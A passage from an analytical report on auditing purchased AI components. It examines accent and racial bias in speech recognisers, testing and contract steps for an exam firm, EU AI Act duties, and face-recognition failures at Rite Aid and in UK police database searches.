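Speech services can do much worse in the field than their marketing suggests. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number spoken. Microsoft's guidance, quoted in *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, treats 5% to 10% as good, 20% as acceptable and 30% or more as poor. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on recordings of patients talking to nurses at home. The average word error rate was 59% for Amazon's general service, 62% for its medical service and 84% for Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. A buyer would have gained nothing by choosing Amazon's medical service over its general one for these conversations. Some extremely poor transcriptions raised the averages, but even the lowest median was 39%. All the systems did better for white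 patients than for Black patients.

Many suppliers of medical AI do not publish enough for a hospital to judge whether their tests apply to its patients. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* reports on a study of 151 imaging algorithms that US regulators cleared between 2008 and 2021. For 64.2% of them, the public summary reported validation on clinical data, but only 4% gave the participants' demographics. In Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*, a radiologist named Allen says his patients in Alabama have unusually high rates of obesity and hypertension. He would like suppliers who quote good results to "come and see what will work at our practice".

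The supplier may also have tested against another country's law. Lewicki and colleagues cite a study of hiring tools in which every supplier that made concrete fairness claims referred to the US four-fifths rule, which has no equivalent in UK or EU law.

### Contracts, recordings, thresholds and repairs

Lewicki and colleagues describe AI APIs as sold "as-is", meaning that the buyer gets a ready-made model and can change little or nothing about it. In a contract, "as-is" usually means that the seller promises nothing about quality. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, one supplier's contract with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid expressly disclaimed the accuracy of the supplier's face recognition.

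Some limits on testing are technical. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) report in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’* that Microsoft limited how fast customers could send requests to its face service, and that Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in one image. These limits may have hindered mass surveillance, but they would also slow an auditor with 30,000 pictures to check. The suppliers in the study billed by use, so test cases cost as much as real ones. Suppliers also worry that someone could copy a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and a thorough audit can look much the same to them.

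Even a firm that is free to test may have no suitable recordings. It may hold thousands of hours of customers' speech, but the customers rarely agreed to its use in tests, and nobody noted their accents. The UK bank NatWest had this problem with a voice assistant. Its researchers knew of no public set of spoken financial questions labelled by British accent, so they made one, which *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) describes. They recorded 90 people, each of whom spoke at least 20 questions from a list of 200, and kept 2,919 recordings. The speakers described their accents in 76 ways, which the researchers sorted into four groups.

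The whole set lasts just under four hours, so a firm much smaller than a bank could make something similar. But people who speak scripted questions in a quiet room hesitate less than customers do. The researchers added noise and poor phone lines afterwards, which helps make up for the quiet room but not for the lack of hesitation. Hospitals face further obstacles to testing AI on local patients, and *establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging* lists health privacy and intellectual property among them.

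Suppliers often let the buyer set the threshold because they cannot know how much harm each kind of error will do. This is sensible, but the buyer needs local data to choose well. A transcript's confidence score, like the 93% at Foodstuffs, is not the probability of a correct result, and transcripts with the same score may contain more errors when the recording comes from a noisy exam hall. A threshold can also affect some groups much more than others, as it did in face searches on the UK's Police National Database.

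If testing does reveal a fault, the buyer usually cannot retrain the recogniser. Public criticism can lead suppliers to make repairs, as it did after Gender Shades, but a single customer has less influence. NatWest's data rules allowed its researchers to fine-tune, or train further, only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning a small one, Nemotron, on British financial speech cut its word error rate from 18.2% to 16.1% and the gap between its best and worst accent groups from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5. Yet a closed service from Cohere, which the bank could not adjust, had a lower error rate of 15.3% and a similar gap of 1.6 points. The ability to repair a model is valuable, but a buyer who insists on it could easily end up with a worse recogniser.

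### Speech-recognition audits since 2020

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers through speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the services got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of white speakers'.

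The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. This pointed to the way the services processed sound. The test shows that outsiders can sometimes narrow down a fault inside a closed component. Customers would have struggled to learn about the problem from the suppliers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with corporate disclosures, classes this incident as undisclosed by all five companies both before and after the study.

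Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four commercial services on speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The researchers describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's rate was 21% for both white and African American speakers. They tested only four speakers from each group, in 2022, so the results are not a sound basis for a buyer to rank suppliers.

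Newer systems have not reliably solved the problem. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers in one set, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers in another. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems were much worse than older ones on minority accents, in one case by 65 points. Choosing the worst accent overstates the typical gap, but it is the right comparison for a firm whose customers have that accent.

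One likely reason for the slow progress is that developers seldom check how their systems handle different accents. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems considered accent diversity at all.

The word error rate also treats every word as equally important. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, argue that it hides failures that mainly affect marginalised and atypical speakers. A review of clinical speech recognition, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, describes evaluations in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. Missing one "uh-uh" barely changes the error rate, even if it was a patient's only answer to a question about chest pain.

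NatWest's assistant had similar trouble with dates and numbers. Only 43.3% of transcriptions reproduced the phrase "last quarter" exactly. Some recognisers transcribed 60 days as 16 or 6, and the assistant then calculated the customer's spending over the wrong period. Haq and colleagues consider this worse than a failed request, because a customer can repeat a failed request but may well believe a wrong total.

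Some recent products do not use a separate transcript. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two closed models that listen to a spoken question and answer it aloud. They answered about 94% of questions correctly for General American voices, but only 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented voices. If the exam firm switched to such a model, it could still measure the gap, but it would lose the intermediate text that helps it find the cause.

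### Tracing a wrong mark

Suppose the exam firm's recogniser produces a bad transcript, meaning one with an error that changes the meaning, for 5% of answers from group A and 15% from group B. The marking software gives the wrong mark to 40% of bad transcripts and 4% of good ones. The share of wrong marks is therefore:

Group A: (5% × 40%) + (95% × 4%) = 2.0% + 3.8% = 5.8%

Group B: (15% × 40%) + (85% × 4%) = 6.0% + 3.4% = 9.4%

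The recogniser fails three times as often for group B, but group B gets only about 1.6 times as many wrong marks, because the marking software often reaches the right mark from a bad transcript and sometimes reaches the wrong mark from a good one. An auditor would therefore underestimate how unevenly the recogniser works by testing only the whole product, or overestimate how unevenly the students fare by testing only the recogniser.

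The firm can use these figures to see where an improvement would help. With perfect transcripts, 4% of marks would be wrong in both groups, so the whole gap of 3.6 percentage points comes from transcription. The firm could still reduce the gap without the supplier's help. If it made the marking software more tolerant, so that only 20% of bad transcripts led to wrong marks, the error rates would fall to 4.8% and 6.4%.

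The final marks alone would not have revealed any of this, because the same 5.8% and 9.4% could arise if the recogniser produced 5% bad transcripts for both groups and the firm's own software wrongly marked 7.8% of group B's good transcripts, perhaps because it penalised that group's phrasing. To tell the two explanations apart, the firm can have people transcribe a sample of answers and give the marking software the correct text. If group B's error rate falls to about 4%, the recogniser's transcripts were the problem. If it stays near 8%, the firm has to repair its own software.

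Testing the recogniser separately also takes fewer cases. By the formula for comparing two error rates, the firm needs about 140 answers from each group to detect the difference in bad transcripts, but about 850 from each to detect the difference in final marks. Even with 850 answers from group A, only about 43 would have bad transcripts, so the estimate that 40% of bad transcripts lead to wrong marks would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. These numbers assume one answer per student.

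If the transcripts are at fault, the firm still doesn't know why. The supplier may have trained the recogniser on too few voices like those in group B, or the recogniser may replace technical terms with common words. The firm can test some of these explanations by having both groups read identical sentences, as Koenecke and colleagues did, but it cannot inspect the training or change the recogniser.

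A firm that builds on another company's recogniser should check its own setup before blaming the supplier. NatWest's researchers found that Qwen3-ASR, an open-weight model, had a word error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speakers on complete recordings. When they fed it the audio in one-second chunks, to imitate live transcription, the rate rose to 22.2%. The rates for the other accent groups rose by no more than 2.6 points. The model was the same in both tests, so a firm that had seen only the second result could easily have blamed the supplier for the extra errors caused by the chunking.

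### A procedure for the integrator

The exam firm could check its product in seven steps.

| Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand version and test records | Some bargaining power | Whatever the supplier did not test |
| Build a local test set | Speakers' time, human transcripts, secure storage | Accents nobody recruited, nervous exam speech |
| Test the recogniser alone, then the whole product | Request fees and human marking | Rare faults, and causes inside the model |
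| Choose the threshold on local data | A second set of cases to check the choice | Changes in students or microphones |
| Compare suppliers | Fees and engineering work for each one | Faults that all the suppliers share |
| Add fallbacks | Staff time for every referred answer | Mistakes that come with a high score |
| Write audit rights into the contract | Legal fees, possibly a higher price | Faults the supplier finds but won't repair |

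The records should include the exact version of the recogniser, the test conditions, the error rates by group and the number of people in each group. A supplier that has no results for a group should say so, so that the firm knows where to focus its own tests. The supplier should also agree to announce new versions.

For the local test set, the firm could pay people to act out an oral exam. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) did something similar with customer-service calls, collecting 129 hours of unscripted speech in 14 accents without using any real customer's data. Because the recordings were new, the models were less likely to have already trained on them. Even models with good average results did much worse on some accents than others. The exam firm will have to send its recordings to the supplier's servers to run the test, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training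 on them.

The firm should keep every transcript it marks. *mu-bench* (2026), a comparison of commercial speech services, sent each recording twice in a row. OpenAI returned a different transcript for 45% of the identical requests and ElevenLabs for 20%, while Google, Azure and Deepgram hardly varied. The overall error rates moved by at most 0.4 points, so the variation matters little for an average. But a student who appeals against a mark could get a different transcript the second time, and without the original the firm could not show what its software had marked.

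Auditors also need to trace the numbers back to individual failures. Davis and colleagues quote a framework by Mahajan and colleagues (2020) for checking radiology AI together with its vendors. A hospital tests the product on scans new to the algorithm, and then a radiologist and a data scientist "sit together for hours" reading every case in which it failed. The framework also covers testing in actual use. For the exam firm, a language teacher and an engineer could do the same with bad transcripts. This takes a lot of expensive staff time, and the paper doesn't measure how much the method improves the products. The method also depends on a cooperative vendor.

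Comparing suppliers is probably the most worthwhile of the seven steps, because the differences can be large. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that word error rates were higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers by 2.15 percentage points with ElevenLabs Scribe and 8.04 points with AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. But the best choice depends on the job. In *mu-bench*, Google's error rate was 6.4% on ordinary speech and 17.7% on details that callers had to provide, while ElevenLabs had 16.6% on both. Google would therefore be clearly better for a history exam, but the two would perform about equally for a bank taking account details over the phone.

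The threshold determines how much work the fallback creates. Suppose the firm refers low-scoring answers to a person, who corrects the transcript, and its threshold catches 60% of bad transcripts in each group along with 10% of good ones. Wrong marks would fall to 4.7% for group A and 6.2% for group B. But staff would handle 12.5% of group A's answers and 17.5% of group B's, so group B's students would more often wait for their results. The firm should choose the threshold with one set of answers and check it with another, because a threshold fitted to one sample nearly always performs better on that sample than in use.

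Audit rights are normal in some other industries. Davis and colleagues note that medical device makers audit their outside suppliers under the international standard ISO 13485. Only about a quarter of the AI audits they reviewed discuss involving external vendors, mostly to help with the records. The exam firm's contract should allow it to test the recogniser, share the results with colleges and their auditors, and leave without penalty if the supplier does not correct a serious fault by an agreed date. A large supplier may refuse to negotiate any of this with a small customer, but it might agree more readily to one independent audit whose report all its customers could read.

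Mökander and Floridi recommend adding such requirements to a company's existing purchasing process, because staff tend to see duplicate procedures as unnecessary. Purchasing is also the right time to raise them, since the company can still choose another supplier.

### Who owes whom information

The EU's AI Act requires some of this exchange, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools for marking students and assessing job applicants. The exam firm would be the "provider" of the exam tool because it puts the tool on the market under its own name. As provider, it would have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and give the college instructions that describe that accuracy. The speech-to-text supplier would not be the provider of the exam tool, even if its component caused most of the unequal marks.

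Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider and the supplier of such a component to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The article does not list the documents a supplier must hand over, so the exam firm would be wise to name the version records and the test results for each accent in the agreement.

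Responsibility can also move from one company to another. A college that put its own name on the exam tool, or substantially modified it, could become the provider. So could a firm that bought an ordinary transcription system and changed its purpose to marking exams. The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use may be enough. Davis and colleagues cite legal scholars who find it unclear how much an integrator has to modify a system before new obligations begin.

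Lewicki and colleagues argued that an earlier draft, in which the corresponding rules were in Article 28, would make downstream firms responsible for systems they had neither the information to assess nor the technical power to correct. The written agreement partly addresses the lack of information. It doesn't help much with the lack of technical power, because a supplier can provide every document the exam firm asks for and still decline to retrain its recogniser. The article also protects trade secrets, and the two companies may disagree about what counts as one.

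### How much suppliers can fairly keep to themselves

A supplier with thousands of customers cannot test its recogniser in every exam hall. Lewicki and colleagues accept that no supplier could account for every context, and they think buyers are often better placed to test for their own. The exam firm knows which students will use its tool, what they will talk about and how good the microphones are. General tests are also useful because they let buyers compare services under the same conditions.

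This argument is less convincing for groups that appear among many customers' users. If a hundred integrators serve people with Scottish accents, it is wasteful for each to recruit its own Scottish speakers when the supplier could run the test once and publish the result. The supplier can also test every new version before releasing it, while customers can test it only afterwards. Lewicki and colleagues suggest that if the list of a service's assumptions and limitations becomes overwhelming, the supplier should consider not selling it as a general service.

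The recogniser's maker has a strong case for keeping its weights and training methods secret, as well as its training recordings, which may contain the voices of people who never agreed to share them. It has a much weaker case for withholding the version number or the error rate for each accent, which the exam firm needs most.

Customers' work can be commercially sensitive too, so they may object if a supplier monitors how they use its service, as Javadi and colleagues point out. The exam firm might have to share students' recordings before the supplier could reproduce a fault, and the students might reasonably refuse. Recordings of paid volunteers making the same kinds of mistake would usually be enough to reproduce it.

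## Two face-recognition cases: Rite Aid and the UK Police National Database

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, and the British police both used face-recognition systems from outside suppliers, and both could choose the match threshold. According to US regulators, Rite Aid never measured how often its system was wrong. The police had the results of a careful independent test, but went back to a threshold they knew produced more false matches for some groups.

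### Rite Aid's watchlist

Most public detail about Rite Aid comes from the complaint that the FTC (2023), the US consumer-protection regulator, filed in federal court that December. The case settled, so no court has tested the allegations. Rite Aid said at the time that it fundamentally disagreed with them. It said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

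The FTC says Rite Aid's face-recognition programme ran from 2012 to 2020 in hundreds of stores. The complaint describes just over 130 stores as a majority of those with the technology, which implies a total of about 270 at most. That may well be a limited number for a national chain, but eight years is long for a pilot, and the FTC describes a trial in a few stores before the wider rollout.

Two vendors, unnamed in the complaint, supplied and supported the technology. Rite Aid controlled the watchlist and chose the threshold in consultation with the vendors. It trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, whose pictures it generally kept indefinitely. When the system found a match, an employee's phone showed the two pictures and an instruction, most commonly to approach the person, ask them to leave and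 call the police if they refused.

The alerts generally left out the matcher's score. Hiding a score can help a trained reviewer judge the faces independently, but the FTC alleges that Rite Aid never taught its staff how to compare faces. Company policy called for one or two hours of training, mostly on using the website and the app. In nearly all cases, Rite Aid had no record that employees had received it.

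### No test before, no count after

Rite Aid allegedly did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the face-recognition system for accuracy, although the contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. It then ran its trial without working out how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again sought no test results. The second vendor's alerts warned of a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. These disclaimers should have prompted Rite Aid to find out how accurate the systems were, though they don't show that either was inaccurate.

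Rite Aid had sensible rules for watchlist photographs, which required even lighting, both ears visible and no glasses. According to the FTC, staff regularly broke these rules. One employee told a vendor that most pictures from the face-recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight and many incidents happened at night. An executive reported that a single new entry, which told staff to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day someone added it.

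The first vendor's system could not record whether an alert was right. The second vendor's system let employees mark a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but they recorded none for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Staff were also supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name.

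### Finding errors in incomplete records

There were too few outcomes on file to calculate a reliable error rate, so the FTC looked at where and when alerts occurred. It found more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had created the watchlist entry. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same entry in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

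| Where staff created the entry | Alerts it produced | Why many were probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York | Over 1,000 between 16 May and July 2020 | Over 99% came from in or near Los Angeles; every recorded outcome was "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle | Hundreds in about eight months | Over half came from in or near New York City, fewer than 10% from the Seattle area |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Hundreds in about eight months | Stores in Los Angeles, Detroit and New York State reported the same person within about 24 hours |

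This method needs no ground truth, since nobody can be in Los Angeles and New York at once. An internal auditor could have used it with little more than a spreadsheet. It finds only some of the errors, because if the system mistook a Los Angeles shopper for a Los Angeles shoplifter, the match would look plausible.

The Bronx entry produced nearly 5% of all alerts in its period, so the whole system must have produced more than 20,000 in those weeks. Rite Aid could have prevented the entry's alerts by removing that one photograph. It could also have limited each entry to stores near the original incident. Someone banned in the Bronx was very unlikely to visit a store in Los Angeles, so sharing the entry across the country added many chances of a false match and very few of a true one.

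The evidence on race and sex is less direct because Rite Aid had not measured errors by group, so the FTC relied on the matcher's scores. Alerts with low scores were more often wrong. These alerts were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and also more common for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. An area's population is only a rough guide to who set off an alert, so these patterns cannot give an error rate for Black shoppers.

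About 60% of the Rite Aid stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores. This choice of stores would have exposed people in those areas to more searches and more mistakes even if the matcher had been equally accurate for all groups.

In one alleged mistake, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and staff called the police and asked her to leave before noticing the error. Employees elsewhere allegedly stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset.

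Rite Aid staff could see that the system was failing. Some of them complained about alerts for people who had been enrolled in the system far away, and customers complained too. The company had enough warning to start counting false matches, but an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

### The December 2023 order

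The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, it also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the order needed approval from both the bankruptcy court and the federal district court.

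The order also covers other automated systems that use biometric data for security. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, Rite Aid would need good evidence that such a system was accurate before deploying it. It would also have to train staff, keep testing the system and shut it down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracy was contributing to a risk of harm. It would have to notify people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert, and answer their complaints in writing.

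These terms supply much of what the programme had lacked, but they came more than three years after it ended.

### How the UK police search works

The Police National Database lets British forces share intelligence, including about 19 million photographs taken of people at police stations. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides it in collaboration with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). The ministry's *Summary* (2025) says that face searching began in 2013 and was upgraded in 2021. Cognitec supplies the matching software, and police make around 25,000 searches a month.

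An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares this "probe" with the custody photographs and lists the most similar faces. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who should review it and look for other evidence before acting.

A false match in a shop puts the visitor on camera at risk. A police search can instead bring suspicion on someone whose old custody photograph resembles the probe image. That person may live far from the crime and never learn of the search.

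### What the National Physical Laboratory tested

The Home Office commissioned a test in late 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The full results appeared in December 2025 in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which covers Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan version 5.5.

The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They included 168 white, 98 Asian and 111 Black people, aged between 12 and 76. The laboratory put one custody-style photograph of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images, split equally among white, Asian and Black men and women. It then searched the database using other photographs of the volunteers, including selfies and outdoor pictures.

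In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photograph was in the database. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of these that returned the right person. For another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out, so any match was false, and the share that returned a match is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

With no threshold, the right person was the top match in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the right person isn't in the database. The next table gives the results at three thresholds.

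| Group | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate averaged 2.7% but differed greatly between groups. At 0.9 there were no false matches in any group, but the system missed 17% of the Black men it should have found and only 1% of the Asian men. A missed match does not harm the suspect, though it may matter a lot to the victim.

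An intermediate setting of 0.85 worked well on these pictures. The FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and 0.2% overall, and the TPIR was still 97.4%. Moving from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black women by almost 90% and lost fewer than two in every 100 true matches.

The group results are less precise than the number of searches suggests, because the laboratory searched for each volunteer several times. The laboratory's standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate at 0.8 could be from about 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself, because one person accounts for all the false matches. The difference between the groups is well established, but the popular claim that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women relies too heavily on that one person.

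Who falls under suspicion also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7 as if the mix of people in the probe images matched arrest figures. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but would account for 9% of the false matches. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and would account for 27% of the false matches, while White men made up 69% and would account for 29%. These shares assume the laboratory's evenly divided database, and the real one has a different mix.

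The test was competent but had clear limits. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so each probe has many more chances to resemble the wrong person. The laboratory did not test the officers who check the results, so the FPIR does not measure how often people are wrongly suspected.

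### The threshold goes up and comes down

Officials knew of the bias long before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. It reports that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under.

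The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches would return a potential match each month.

The documents acknowledge that the change reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but say it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Supporting that conclusion requires knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which the figures of 56% and 14% don't show.

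At the higher threshold, only 14% of searches returned anything. If that threshold still caught 92% of true matches, as 0.9 did in the laboratory, at most about 15% of searches had a true match to find. Before the change, 56% of searches returned something, so at least 41 of every 56 results would have contained only wrong faces, and the police would have lost very little by giving them up.

The forces could reply that blurred pictures score lower than good ones, so a high threshold also removes many true matches. If the higher threshold kept only a quarter of the true matches, all 56% of the earlier searches could have contained the right person, and the forces' complaint would be fair. The police could have tested this by running the probe images from a few hundred closed cases at both thresholds, using cases in which other evidence had established who the suspect was. They would have needed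 to include cases that face recognition had not helped to solve, or the sample would have favoured the old setting.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the ministry's *Summary* says that at the operational setting, the algorithm found the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the published test, the threshold was about 0.8 or lower, where the FPIR for Black women was roughly 10% or more. The *Summary* describes this as a greater likelihood of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates the results in the table above.

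Officials relied heavily on human review. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step", and its *Summary* says the police reissued their guidance and training. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match. The test report, the government's summary and the newspaper account contain no comment from Cognitec, including on the threshold.

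The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also learned of the bias late, more than a year after the police chiefs were told. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had found out only the previous week. She called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

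### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office had by then bought a new algorithm from another supplier, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Idemia uses a different scale for its scores. The lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group.

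Outside the range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 7727, the system found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold of 2010, people under 42 had more false matches than older people. The Home Office told journalists that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", but its *Summary* more accurately says that the police can use the algorithm at settings without significant variation between groups.

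The two algorithms are easier to compare at settings with similar overall rates of false matches.

| Group | FPIR, Cognitec at 0.8 | FPIR, Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly across demographic groups. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences at this setting, but with only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, it could easily have missed a real difference.

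The perfect score also needs caution, because finding no false matches among 60 Black women is still compatible with about one Black woman in 20 being prone to them. The laboratory identified the ideal threshold range from the same pictures it used to measure performance. In actual use, a database 100 times larger would tend to raise the highest false-match score, and poor photographs would lower some true-match scores, so the gap between them could close. The result is a good reason to prefer Idemia, but the police would still need to test it on their own probe images before choosing a threshold.

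### Inspections and promises in 2026

The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operational use early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. It also asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, to examine how police forces were using face searches.

In November, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. This suggests that the replacement was not yet fully in use during the inspection.

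They also found weaknesses in the human review that officials had relied on. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some made too few further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate investigative action. Users had submitted blurred probe images and images with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still be falsely matched.

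These findings don't give a rate of wrongful suspicion either. The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that the police were not logging their use of the searches, so people could wrongly become suspects without learning why. If so, an auditor would have the same difficulty as at Rite Aid, where most alerts had no recorded outcome.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, carried out its own audits. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that it had examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police, and that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition, which scans people in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO eventually made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of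 them at least in part. The recommendations included checking that systems were accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

The government announced new legislation on 4 November, and in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) the Home Office promises an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology. How useful the watchdog is in a dispute like the one over the threshold will depend on whether it can see the setting, the test results and the reasons for any change, and whether it can overrule the police.

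### A measurement without a decision rule

Rite Aid's failure was the easier one to prevent. An audit of even one month's alerts would have shown that the records were mostly blank and that some photographs were triggering alerts across the country. The company could have done this audit without access to the matcher's internals or help from its vendors.

The police had much better evidence but no public rule for acting on it. In this report's terms, the National Physical Laboratory carried out an evaluation, though it did define fairness. It counted a system as "equitable" if groups do not differ, if any difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference is inconsequential for the people concerned. Cognitec at 0.8 fails the first two conditions. The third depends on what officers do with a false match, which the laboratory did not test. The laboratory declared Idemia equitable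 within the ideal range but gave no overall verdict on Cognitec.

A criterion written in advance could have required, for example, an FPIR of at most 1% for every group and a TPIR of at least 95% (both numbers are invented). On the laboratory's pictures, a setting of 0.8 would have failed because it produced too many false matches, and 0.9 because it missed too many true ones. At 0.85, the measured FPIR for Black women was 1.2%, still slightly over the limit, so the police would have had to look for a setting just above 0.85. Forces could have argued that the limits were wrong for their work, but they would have had to produce evidence about true matches instead of a count of leads.

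The criterion would also need an owner who did not benefit from a long list of suspects. The NPCC both ordered the higher threshold and withdrew it under pressure from the forces it represents. Rite Aid itself chose the threshold, ran the watchlist and decided whether to count the errors. Changing suppliers does not solve this problem. Rite Aid changed vendors and still didn't check, and the police could set the threshold on Idemia's system badly too.

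### What two cases cannot show

These two cases don't show how common such failures are. Both became public because something had gone wrong and someone had the means to uncover it. The FTC could study Rite Aid's internal records, and Wilding and Boffey saw documents that the police had not published. A retailer would rarely attract this attention if it measured and corrected its errors, or if it measured nothing and no regulator was examining it.

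The threshold increase at Foodstuffs North Island is one counterexample. Police in Western Australia reported only nine incorrect alerts from a trial that scanned 1.38 million faces, though Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated the error rate. Rite Aid's programme ended in 2020, so its errors are poor evidence about the matchers on sale now. UK police are unusual in having public laboratory tests of their systems. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, names NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the main suppliers to UK police, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested an algorithm from each.

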